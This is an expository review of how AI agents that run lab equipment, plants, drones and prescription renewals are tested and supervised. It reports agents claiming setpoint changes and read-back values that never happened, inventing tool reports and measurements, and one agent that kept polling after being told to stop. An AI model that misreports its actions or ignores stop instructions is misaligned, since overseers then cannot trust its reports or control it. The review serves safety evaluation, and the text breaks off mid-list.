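*Hardware-in-the-loop* testing replaces part of a simulation with the real device. *Dominant Transient Stability of the Co-located PLL-Based Grid-Following Renewable Plant* (2026) simulated a power grid in real time and ran the controllers for its renewable plant on real processor boards. The simulator sent the boards voltage and current readings, and the boards sent back switching signals, much as they would in a power station. An engineer could connect the rooftop tank's valve controller to a simulated tank in the same way. This would expose a controller that acknowledges a command in manual mode without acting on it.

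Such tests can reveal behaviour that pure simulation misses. In *A Modulation Strategy for Bidirectional Integrated Onboard and Wireless EV Charging* (2026), a hardware-in-the-loop run showed a brief drop in output power at the start of charging control that the earlier simulation had not. The cause of such a difference can be hard to identify because the test rig has its own effects. *Grid-Compliance Testing of Wind Turbines through Virtualized Component Tests* (2026) describes how a rig adds delays and can't reproduce very fast changes. The rig's developers therefore simulate the whole arrangement with and without it to check that it doesn't distort the result too much.

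Hardware is also a useful check on what an agent reports about its own work. *LoopHIL* (2026) had six language models build radio links with real equipment and graded every run using a separate measurement of the hardware. The smaller models often reported results that the measurement didn't support.

The method tests only the parts that are real. A valve controller connected to a simulated tank gets its level readings from the simulation, so the test includes a stuck sensor only if someone thought to program one. Cheerla similarly objects to studies that draw conclusions about a whole data centre from laboratory tests of a single power supply.

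### A simulated robot arm

Robotics researchers have also tested gates mainly in simulation. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, built one for a robot arm on a mobile base, along with a monitor that watches the arm while it moves. In 1,000 randomized trials in the Gazebo simulator, the gate stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorized actions before they began and refused no legitimate ones. The monitor detected 61.3 per cent of violations that occurred during an action, but only 24.8 per cent of those in which a person came too close to the arm.

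The figure is low because the monitor is designed to react to people only when the operator has set it for a space they share with the robot. It would not protect someone who walks into an area the operator believed to be empty. The simulation exposed this dangerous assumption without anyone getting hurt.

The overall detection rate is much less informative, because the simulated monitor has no real sensors. It detects a violation with a probability that the researchers set for each environment, and their settings implied an overall rate of about 60 per cent before any trial began. When they varied the setting from zero to one, detection rose from zero to 96.4 per cent. Qin and colleagues acknowledge this circularity, but argue that the results still show how detection trades off against unsafe movement. Knowing that trade-off may help someone tune the monitor, but the simulation can't show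 whether a camera would notice a person in poor light.

The test also simulated human approval. The gate blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but a random draw decided which requests had it, so the test did not measure whether a supervisor reviewing the fortieth request of a shift would decide correctly. The gate's average decision time of 0.47 microseconds also excludes the time for messages between programs on a real robot, which typically take 100 to 500 microseconds each.

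Bad results in a simulation are often more useful than good ones. Xia cites NRT-Bench, a simulated nuclear control room in which sustained adversarial conversations caused teams of language-model operators to lose critical safety functions. A plant manager has good reason to act on that result even if the simulated reactor is crude. Keeping the simulated reactor safe would have been much weaker evidence, since the real plant has faults and distractions that the simulation may lack. Zhu and Cai observe that evidence of agents recovering from mistakes often comes only from settings that researchers can reset.

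Qin and colleagues left trials on a real robot for future work. Those trials would need to measure how far the arm travels after the monitor sends a stop command, with a load in its gripper and a person-sized obstacle in its path.

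## Tests on real equipment

In a few recent experiments, language-model agents ran real machines while someone else measured the results. The samples are small, but tests on real equipment can expose failures that a simulator's designers did not anticipate.

### An X-ray mirror with a limit fixed beforehand

In *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) had an agent make X-ray mirrors. Each mirror was a stack of very thin layers, consisting of 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon. The thickness of one pair, called the period, determines which wavelength the mirror reflects at which angle. The target period was 6.85 nanometres.

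The machine deposits each material while a shutter is open, so the agent had to turn thicknesses into shutter times. According to the laboratory's records, carbon built up at 0.0403 nanometres per second. Carbon was to make up 78.5 per cent of each pair, which gave a time of

0.785 × 6.85 / 0.0403 ≈ 133.4 seconds.

Before the agent made anything, the researchers decided to accept a mirror only if its mean period was within 3 per cent of the target. Three earlier mirrors made with identical timings had differed by 1.7 per cent, so a much stricter limit would have failed some mirrors for ordinary variation. An X-ray instrument outside the laboratory measured each mirror, and a person entered the results. The agent's account could read and write only its own project, so the agent could not alter the measurements or copy the earlier recipes.

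| Recipe | Mean period (nm) | Difference from target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the recorded rates, first mirror | 8.254 | 20.5% | Fail |
| Same recipe, second mirror | 8.191 | 19.6% | Fail |
| Agent's first correction | 6.695 | 2.26% | Pass |
| Agent's second correction | 6.796 | 0.79% | Pass |

The failed recipe had passed the control software's checks without a warning, and the machine carried out every step without an alarm, so signed receipts would have recorded two flawless runs. The two mirrors agreed to within 0.8 per cent, which pointed to a systematic error, and measurements showed that carbon was building up about 30 per cent faster than the recorded rate. Given those results, the agent calculated new rates and cut the carbon time to 103.6 seconds.

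The agent probably wasn't to blame for the first error. Its shutter times nearly matched those in the laboratory's existing recipe, so a person relying on the same notes would presumably have made the same mirror. Penkov and colleagues planned to check this with a recipe that a person would write for the new control software, but they never ran it and instead compared the agent's mirrors with the target. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can correct a process from measurements, but not whether a technician would have done better or how much the change of software contributed to the error.

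Choosing the measure in advance mattered as much as choosing the limit. The first pair of layers in the third mirror was 3.23 per cent off target and would have failed on its own, but the researchers had already chosen the mean as their measure. That measure did not cover the ruthenium layer beneath the stack, which was meant to be 19.7 nanometres thick but was only about 13 in all four mirrors, including the two that passed. The agent did not correct this before the experiments ended.

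### Hazards in the machine's interface

Penkov and colleagues list 16 defects that running the agent exposed, mostly in the software around it. In their system, a command returns "success" as soon as the control application accepts it. If a safety rule then blocks the command, the refusal appears only in an event log.

One hazard came from manual commands, which take different forms for different devices. A valve needs a plain value, while a power supply needs a named instruction. The application accepted one wrongly formed command, then discarded it without logging anything, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it had stayed off.

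The remedy Penkov and colleagues recommend is to read the device's state after every command, but this doesn't work if the readings are out of date, as the power readings were in the first run with the real chamber. The power supplies were delivering zero volts, and the agent couldn't see that the glowing gas needed for deposition had never formed. A researcher standing at the machine noticed and ordered a stop. The abort command returned at once, but the shutdown took about 30 seconds.

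Two other mistakes passed every software check. In the machine's configuration file, the labels of the argon and nitrogen valves were swapped. The emulator, a software imitation of the machine that is used for practice, read the same file, so recipes that worked in the emulator would have opened the wrong valve in the real chamber. This was a shared-evidence failure, and a researcher found it only while writing instructions for the agent. Later, an operator forgot to load the glass, and the machine ran a complete recipe on an empty holder. The machine had no sensor for the glass, but a thickness check the same day caught the mistake.

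Penkov owns the company that sells the control software, so it is to the team's credit that they reported 16 defects in it. They attribute none of these defects to the agent, but they list the agent's bad decisions separately. In one case, the agent kept checking whether the machine had become available when it had been instructed to stop. Nobody deliberately attacked the safety controls, so the study doesn't show how well they would withstand misuse.

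### An air-handling plant

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tested agents on a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The plant uses commercial equipment, and several research groups depend on it daily. The agents changed *setpoints*, the target values that the plant's ordinary controllers are designed to maintain.

In eight of the 14 live runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber (a measure of its moisture) to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by about 0.6 °C. A gate allowed one setpoint per run and limited the size and frequency of changes. It wrote each approved value to the plant, read it back and logged the command.

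The gate refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen were for a setpoint that was off limits in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so the high share of refusals isn't evidence of recklessness. Eleven of the refused commands were for the chilled water, which the plant's guidance recommends adjusting together with the supply air. Giving an agent more knowledge of a plant may therefore lead it to attempt more actions it isn't permitted to take.

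The agents reached the target in 12 of 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs did so within 65 minutes. The chamber was unusually warm at the start of the two failed runs, so the target may have been impossible to reach.

This is weaker evidence of an outcome than the X-ray measurement, because the researchers judged success using the plant's own sensors, which the agents also read. Joo and Kim already disregard one dew-point sensor in the chamber because it reads high. If the sensor used for scoring had drifted in the same way, the agent and the researchers would both have been wrong.

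### Reports of actions that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs, the agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. During one temperature run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes in that time. For four of them, it also gave a value it claimed to have read back. Twice it saw that the setpoint hadn't moved, and it attributed the difference to the plant.

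An operator following those messages might have sent a technician to look for a fault in a working air handler. Checking the gate's log would have shown the operator in seconds that the messages were misleading, because the log contained no commands for that period.

In each run with GLM-5.2, between 24 and 68 per cent of the factual claims had no support in the evidence available when they were made. With GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, the range was 4 to 19 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two AI judges that scored the claims, but the other judge's scores followed the same pattern from run to run.

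*APEXA* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, where agents analyse data from a powerful X-ray source. When asked to compare two calibrations, models returned a full report with a table, file sizes and the conclusion that the files were identical. The commands had never run and the files did not exist. One cause was a gateway between the model and its tools that could drop a request without reporting it.

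Their remedy is a check outside the model. If a response contains a request to use a tool but no tool ran, the software withholds the answer and forces another attempt. After repeated failures, it reports that no tool ran. As described, this check might miss an agent that describes a setpoint change without trying to make one, as some in the Korean plant seem to have done. The answer can also be wrong when a tool does run. Tripathi and colleagues note that some fitting programs report success while returning roughly the value they started with.

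*LoopHIL*, the radio experiment with a separate hardware check, shows more clearly which models make false claims. Six models each attempted four tasks twice, once with ordinary coding tools and once with software designed for the radio bench. With the bench software, completed runs rose from 13 of 24 to 19 of 24, and false claims of success fell from seven to four. All 11 false claims came from the two smallest models. In some of these runs the model wrote the expected answer into the results file, and in others it generated the "measurement" in software.

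The larger models still made mistakes. Without limits enforced in code, agents transmitted at up to about 80 times the requested power (19 decibels above it). In a further task, agents also had to reduce the transmitter's energy use, and with the special software the share of runs completed fell from 83 to 17 per cent. The software's own check tolerated larger timing errors than the commercial receiver did, so an agent could save power, pass the check and still lose the link.

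False reports can also come from the tools. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, examined 123 failed drone trials, most of them simulated. The models reported 62 as successes, and in 30 of those they were repeating a success message from the researchers' own server. In 20 of the 30, the message meant only that the server had accepted a movement command, and the model went on to the next step before the drone had arrived.

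An independent check can miss errors it doesn't test for. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent that ranked chemical treatments using a real laboratory instrument, and a separate calculation from the signal peaks gave the same ranking. This agreement supports the agent's interpretation of the data but probably wouldn't reveal a badly calibrated instrument. In the drone study, the scoring for simulated ten-second hovers covered altitude and landing but not duration. All 110 attempts passed, although only 26 came within two seconds of the target time.

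### What Anthropic's hardware standard leaves to the laboratory

Each of these teams built its own connection between the agent and the machine. Anthropic wants to replace such custom work with a Model Hardware Standard (MHS), which it opened to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026 (Forlini, *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI*, 2026).

Under the standard, each device has a driver, software that translates between the device and a computer. All drivers use simple commands such as "read" (get the temperature) and "write" (set the temperature). The user adds, in ordinary language, facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. From these the driver produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. With such a file, the agents in the Korean plant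 would not have had to discover their limits by being refused.

The announcement doesn't explain how to choose those limits or test that they work. It also doesn't mention *interlocks*, mechanisms that block a dangerous action regardless of the command, such as a switch that cuts a laser's power when someone opens its enclosure. A laboratory that connects a laser through MHS should therefore assume it has to supply the switch.

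The pilot results are promising but described in little detail. QuEra, a quantum computing company, used an agent to develop a controller that restores a laser to its exact frequency 99.3 per cent of the time without human help. Anthropic does not report the number of attempts or the consequences of the other 0.7 per cent. The figure measures the controller, which engineers may be able to test like any other control program, rather than an agent deciding each adjustment as it goes. Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of drug-response experiment about three times faster than before, but this result does not measure accuracy.

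The most informative pilot for safety was at the biotechnology company Genentech, where foaming protein samples caused errors. Researchers had to guide Claude, Anthropic's model, to the conclusion that the cause was physical and not a software bug. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's physical reasoning still needs expert oversight, and plans to develop more safety evaluations with its partners before releasing the standard openly.

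Much of the remaining work is specific to each process. The laboratory has to check that its descriptions are accurate, since a driver would have passed the swapped gas labels to the agent in a standard format. It also has to choose an outcome to measure, set an acceptance limit and find an instrument that the agent can't influence. MHS shortens integration from weeks or months to hours or minutes, according to Anthropic, but that saving doesn't apply to this work.

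### When a command succeeds and nothing happens

A standard "write" command makes it easier to send an instruction, but a success code can mislead an agent even in ordinary software. *RECEIPT* tested 156 command-line operations that normally prompt the user before acting, for example to confirm that some files should be deleted. The input was closed so that nobody could answer. Eighteen returned the success code without doing what the command requested. Another 12 acted without the usual confirmation, including one that created a security key with an empty passphrase.

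Seven of the eight agent harnesses in the study close the input in this way when no terminal is attached. In one example, a script deleted a database and returned "success", and the agent reported that the data was still there. The 18 failures make up 11.5 per cent of the operations, but the researchers chose operations that prompt for input, so the rate doesn't apply to commands in general.

Having the harness report what each program was waiting for reduced false claims of success from 34 to 9 in 225 runs, with the same five models.

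A physical machine may have no waiting program to inspect. *Unmodeled states and uncertain action outcomes in agentic scanning tunneling microscopy* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of agents to prepare a microscope that images single atoms with a very sharp tip. The motor moving the tip across the sample jammed. The agent first guessed that the tip had moved off the crystal and commanded longer movements. After the operator explained the jam and raised the motor's voltage, the agent commanded another 6,000 steps. Images taken before and after showed that the tip had moved about 6.5 nanometres, slightly less than the thickness of one pair of layers in the X-ray mirror.

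Repeating an action can also undo its effect or make things worse. In another run, an agent applied the same voltage pulse to the tip twice, damaging it the first time and sharpening it the second. Cheng and colleagues had a human expert judge the final images. This check was needed in a run with a deliberately bent tip, where the operator had to reject the agent's claim of success.

ADF-EA, which Li and colleagues built, distinguishes a confirmed failure, which may justify a retry, from missing evidence, which justifies only checking again. For example, it accepts that a simulated heater has reached 80 °C only after three consecutive readings between 79 and 81 °C. The readings must come from a sensor separate from the heater and be no more than 20 seconds old.

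Li and colleagues also prove that no rule can resolve every case. Suppose a pump may or may not have delivered a dose, a second dose is forbidden, and nothing the agent can observe distinguishes the two possibilities. The patient may go without the dose if the agent never repeats the command, or receive two if it does. No controller can guarantee a truthful report, no double dose and eventual delivery in both cases. The laboratory would need a better measurement, or a pump that recognises and ignores a repeated request.

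In the 17 simulated conditions where ADF-EA sent no forbidden commands, two published methods sent 10 and 14, and forwarding every request led to 14. However, in three household simulations, the agent put an object into a container but never received evidence that it had done so. ADF-EA blocked every attempt to repeat the step, so all three tasks ended unfinished. That is reasonable for household tasks, but for a process that can't safely stop halfway, the designers would need another way to confirm the result.

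### Mechanisms and rates

One run is enough to prove that a failure can happen. In the mirror study, a machine accepted a command, discarded it and left a power supply off. Engineers elsewhere can test for the same fault in minutes by disconnecting a supply or leaving a holder empty and checking whether the agent detects the problem. The failures belong in a hazard analysis even if they are rare.

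The same studies provide very little evidence about how often an agent fails. The 14 Korean runs weren't independent, because they shared one plant, two tasks and two models. Even if they had been, 12 successes would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from 57 to 98 per cent. Both of the mirror agent's corrected recipes passed, but a method that failed 78 per cent of the time would pass twice in a row about one time in 20.

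The mirror agent's success rate depends on which attempts are counted. It succeeded in two of two corrected attempts, two of four scored mirrors, or two of the eight chamber attempts that Penkov and colleagues list. Those eight include two aborted starts, the empty holder and a single-layer test film. The team also switched to another model after the first chamber run and amended the instructions three times along the way, so the eight attempts didn't all test the same system.

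Ramos Silva and Burke report that their agents passed 25 of 27 scored flights with real drones, inside a net and with a safety pilot ready to take over by radio. They rightly call the flights demonstrations and decline to calculate a confidence interval. A manager who needs a failure rate for a safety calculation shouldn't derive one from these flights either.

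## Clinical studies and supervised introduction

In the 1980s, doctors gave flecainide and a related drug, encainide, to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats that often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then compared the drugs with a placebo in about 1,500 patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had already reduced. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo. Pharmacies had been filling these prescriptions correctly for years, so their dispensing records would not have revealed the harm.

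The extra heartbeats were a *surrogate outcome*, a measurement used in place of a *patient outcome*, which is how a patient feels, functions or survives. Surrogates are usually chosen because they change sooner or are easier to count. An agent's records seldom include patient outcomes or even surrogates for them.

### What each kind of study can show

Developers usually start with a *retrospective test*, in which the software processes old cases and researchers compare its answers with what clinicians did or what happened next. This endangers nobody, and a bad result can be enough to reject a system. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers ran a widely used sepsis alarm on some 38,000 past hospital stays. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. A good result proves less, because old records cover only what somebody thought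 to ask at the time, and an agent that interviews patients can't ask them anything further.

In *silent running*, the agent works on live cases, but nobody treating the patient sees its answers. This exposes late laboratory results, broken data feeds and changes in the mix of patients. It also allows a fair comparison, because clinicians decide independently of the agent. But silent running doesn't change treatment, so it can't show whether the agent improves patients' outcomes. If the agent would have chosen a different dose from the clinician, the patient's later readings reflect the clinician's dose and provide little evidence about the agent's.

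In *supervised use*, the software affects care only after a clinician approves each decision. This tests the whole process, from the patient's phone to the pharmacy counter, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen without the supervisor, who removes errors before they do harm. The supervisor may also miss errors, because people tend to trust a computer's recommendations too much (*automation bias*).

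A *randomised trial* assigns patients, clinicians or clinics by chance to care with or without the software. Any other differences between the groups are then due to chance, so the trial can separate the effect of the software from the effect of who chooses to use it. Detecting a rare harm requires a large trial. If 1 per cent of patients need emergency treatment within 90 days of an ordinary prescription renewal, a trial would need about 7,700 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 1.5 per cent.

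*Monitoring after release* can cover far more people and detect harms too rare for a trial to find, including those introduced by updates. It usually has no comparison group, and it finds only the harms people notice and report. Researchers have also studied it less. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents and found 105 mainly about behaviour but only 14 about whether a system stays valid over time. They counted papers without judging their quality.

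### Fewer errors, but are patients better?

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) evaluates Penda's AI Consult, a tool that uses a language model to check a clinician's notes during a visit and warn of possible mistakes. The tool only advises, and the clinician still orders every test and drug. An early version, from February 2024, commented only when the clinician asked. Penda scored its comments from 1 to 5, with 1 meaning harmful advice, such as an unnecessary test.

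The study compared clinicians with and without the later version of the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent doctors rated a sample of the visits and found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. When staff later contacted patients, 3.8 per cent of those in the tool group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

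The two findings are compatible because most primary care patients recover anyway, so many errors make no difference to how they feel a week later. If the gap between 4.3 and 3.8 per cent is real, a trial would need about 24,000 patients per group to have a good chance of confirming it, and more if patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The raters worked from the clinicians' notes, which the tool helps to improve, so part of the fall in errors may reflect better note-taking.

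The study is good evidence that advice can improve decisions. Its findings can't be applied to an agent that prescribes, because Penda's clinicians could ignore a bad suggestion.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, has built an agent to issue medical orders. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, suspends certain state rules so the agent may renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. The pilot went live in January 2026, according to TechTarget.

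A renewal has five steps.

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing histories. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. It asks about the condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests.
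4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or refers the case to a physician.
5. The prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can send it back to a physician.

Supervision is due to shrink in three phases. In phase one, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In phase two, the software sends renewals itself and a physician reviews each one afterwards. In phase three, physicians check 5 to 10 per cent each month. Under the original agreement, phase one covered the first 250 patients and phase two the next 1,000, regardless of which medication they were taking.

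The state has since tightened this. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of allergy tablets provide little evidence about renewals of blood thinners. But by the 3/n rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would still be compatible with a serious error rate as high as about one in 83. Medicines within a group can also differ. The agreement's drug list puts aspirin in the same class as the blood thinner apixaban, so if the groups follow those classes, aspirin renewals could count towards moving apixaban into phase two.

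### What 91 per cent agreement means

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives the results of the first five months, all from phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97 per cent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Physicians agreed with 69 per cent of the software's decisions not to renew and called the other 31 per cent overly cautious.

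At these rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals. The first physician would question about 65, and about 22 would have neither physician's support. In phase two, all 720 would reach the pharmacy before a physician saw them. Fierce Healthcare describes phase two as a check of only 10 per cent of cases, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

The 97 per cent agreement rate is the less useful figure because second physicians reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so their reviews could raise the rate but never lower it. Nobody rechecked the roughly 655 cases approved the first time, so any error that both the software and the first physician missed would have gone undetected. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, although the state has started an independent review.

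The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the software as often as they agree with each other. That is a sensible benchmark, since doctors often differ about borderline cases. But the reviewers judged each prescription renewal on the information the software had gathered. If a patient leaves out something important, the reviewing doctor may miss the same problem the software missed.

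The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a dispensing history doesn't reliably include laboratory results, blood pressure, new diagnoses, bad reactions or hospital discharge notes. Flecainide was on Doctronic's original list, and doctors still prescribe it to suitable patients without serious heart damage. Suppose such a patient has a heart attack and the hospital tells them to stop taking it. The pharmacy's record may still show an active prescription, and the patient still has the old bottle. Unless the patient mentions the heart attack, the renewal looks routine to everyone who checks it.

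Clinical experts reviewed the list before launch and removed several drugs, but left flecainide on it. The office proposed dropping flecainide only in May 2026, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about drugs on the list. It has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative found in some headache medicines.

For blood thinners, the memorandum proposes questions about bleeding before each renewal, a physician visit after about 90 days and current laboratory results on file. These conditions are sensible but hard to reconcile with the memorandum's own statement that the list excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring.

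### Compared with what?

The office has a reasonable defence. Many ordinary renewals also happen without a full health record, including those by telehealth doctors and pharmacists. In Utah, pharmacists may dispense an emergency 30-day supply. Refusing a renewal can also do harm, and the memorandum cites an estimate that links about 125,000 US deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. It therefore recommends encouraging patients to connect their health record or accept a free telehealth appointment, but not requiring either.

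The same document concedes that past records matter most for patients with long-term illnesses, the group Doctronic serves. It also says that nobody can yet describe the safety and effectiveness of such renewals with confidence, partly because patients choose whether to use the service. The office expects monitoring to resolve this uncertainty, but more monitoring won't remove the selection bias, because people who choose an AI service may differ from those who don't in ways that no record captures. A trial could randomly assign people who request a renewal to either the software or a prompt appointment with a physician, and compare emergency visits.

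There is little evidence on patient outcomes so far. After about three months, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. The state also had no robust evidence of benefit, because it had left most outcome measures to later phases.

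An absence of harm reports is weak evidence of safety unless there is also evidence that harms get reported. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm from a renewal once the company learns of it, but a patient who goes to hospital with a bleed may never tell the company. Contacting every patient after a month, or matching renewals against hospital admissions, would measure harm independently.

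The state's medical licensing board has been the most persistent critic. Its chair, Alan Smith, speaking for himself, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that members were informed about the programme but given no say in it. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members asked for the programme to be suspended immediately. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), on the grounds that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a fair answer about phase one, but it doesn't justify moving to phase two.

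In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) objected that agreement rates alone can't establish that the software is safe to work independently. It asked for independent, peer-reviewed studies of whether the software misses important problems, wrongly approves or denies renewals, or serves some groups worse than others. These are the right questions, but the current design can answer only some of them. A physician who sees only the software's summary can't count the problems missing from it. The state could have a second physician interview a random sample of patients, with access to their full records but not to the software's recommendation.

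Newer pilots have stricter rules. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three that Utah announced in October. In one, software from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments that no doctor has previously ordered for the patient. Physicians will check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400, then check at least 10 per cent a month, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

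For this type of pilot, the state requires at least 95 per cent agreement with physicians before supervision is reduced. The software must also have missed no "hard stops", which are conditions, such as pregnancy, that require it to block or refer a case. A severe adverse event triggers a return to full review. Doctronic's original agreement listed agreement rates among its benchmarks but set no pass mark. The new pass marks apply to the software's decisions, so it could meet them even if patients' skin did not improve.

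Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and any extension needs a new decision by the state.

### A common interface with medical evidence added

Automated insulin delivery has much stronger evidence, though it uses conventional control programs rather than language models. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. In 2018 and 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created separate categories for sensors, pumps and controllers that can work with other manufacturers' devices.

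The pump rules resemble a general evidence protocol. A pump must authenticate the controller, exchange data reliably, log critical events and remain safe if the connection fails. Similar rules would suit a valve or a laboratory instrument, but the sensor rules are specific to diabetes. Manufacturers must compare sensor readings with accurate laboratory measurements of blood samples taken at the same time. The table gives the minimum share of readings that must fall close to the laboratory value.

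| Sensor reading | Close agreement | Looser agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | Over 85% within 15 mg/dL | Over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | Over 70% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | Over 80% within 15% | Over 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, more than 87 per cent of readings must also be within 20 per cent of the laboratory value. The lower end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval has to exceed each limit, so a small sample won't pass by luck. The rules also forbid the most dangerous error, a sensor reading above 180 when the laboratory value is below 70, because a controller would then give insulin to someone whose glucose was already too low.

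Doctronic's pilot has identity checks, logs and referrals, which roughly correspond to the pump rules. It has no published accuracy limit for the medical history the software collects, although every decision depends on that history.

A controller needs its own clinical evidence, because an accurate sensor doesn't guarantee that the controller works well. In a US trial published in 2019, researchers randomly assigned 168 people with type 1 diabetes to an automated controller or a sensor and pump without one. After six months, the automated group was spending 71 per cent of the time in the target range, compared with 59 per cent for the other group. The adjusted difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day.

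Those figures came from the same sensors that guided the controller. HbA1c, a laboratory blood test that reflects average glucose over about three months, provided an independent check. HbA1c was 0.33 percentage points lower in the automated group.

HbA1c is also a surrogate, but a well-supported one. In an earlier trial of 1,441 people, intensive treatment that lowered HbA1c also greatly reduced diabetic eye disease. The same treatment roughly tripled the rate of severe low-glucose episodes, so researchers have to count those separately. The 2019 trial recorded no severe low-glucose episodes in either group, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin, after the tubing that carries insulin into the body failed.

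### The FDA's position on agents and software changes

States regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates medical devices, but it is unsettled which category a prescribing agent belongs to. Doctronic considers its software part of the practice of medicine, and its executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether they had sought the FDA's permission. According to a *New England Journal of Medicine* article quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer group, the software "should probably be considered a device". Penn LDI, a health policy institute, notes a bill in Congress that would let AI systems prescribe with a state's approval, which suggests that existing law may not allow it.

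US law exempts some decision-support software from device rules if it advises health professionals who can independently review the basis for its advice. A tool like AI Consult might qualify, but the exemption is a poor fit for an agent that sends a prescription before any physician has seen it.

The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Utah's pilot, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). For now, the pilot is running without federal review of its evidence, so validation depends mostly on the state's phases and pass marks.

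The FDA is clearer about updates to software that does count as a device. Its guidance on *predetermined change control plans* is final, while its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life is still a non-binding draft, according to Mirto and colleagues. In a change control plan, the manufacturer describes future changes, sets the tests and acceptance limits for each, and assesses the risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. In the European Union, binding rules also require manufacturers to monitor devices after release.

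Doctronic's case shows why a change control plan would be useful. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many refusals too cautious. If the software had approved every case they described that way, its approval rate would have risen from 72 to about 81 per cent. The physician reviews completed so far apply to the stricter version, and the extra approvals would come from cases which that version refused as too doubtful. A change control plan would require the company to say beforehand how it would test the looser version and what result would stop the change.

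## Field data from automated vehicles

Driverless taxis have produced the largest public record of software acting in the physical world. By the end of June 2026, cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, so outsiders can check much of its record.

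An automated vehicle fits the definition of an AI agent, but it is easier to assess than a language-model agent in a hospital or laboratory. It has one task and few possible actions. Miles driven are a rough measure of exposure, and police have recorded human crashes for decades, whereas nobody has a comparable count of how often plant operators choose a wrong setpoint. Waymo also owns its cars and knows which software each one runs, while a hospital may not learn that its supplier has changed the model. The method of turning events into a rate carries over to other agents, as does the experience of finding a fault that every copy shares.

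### Building a crash-rate comparison

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in five steps.

1. It counts the miles its cars drove with no human driver.
2. It defines the events. The main ones are crashes with any reported injury, crashes with a serious injury or death, and crashes in which an airbag inflates. They come from the reports that NHTSA requires.
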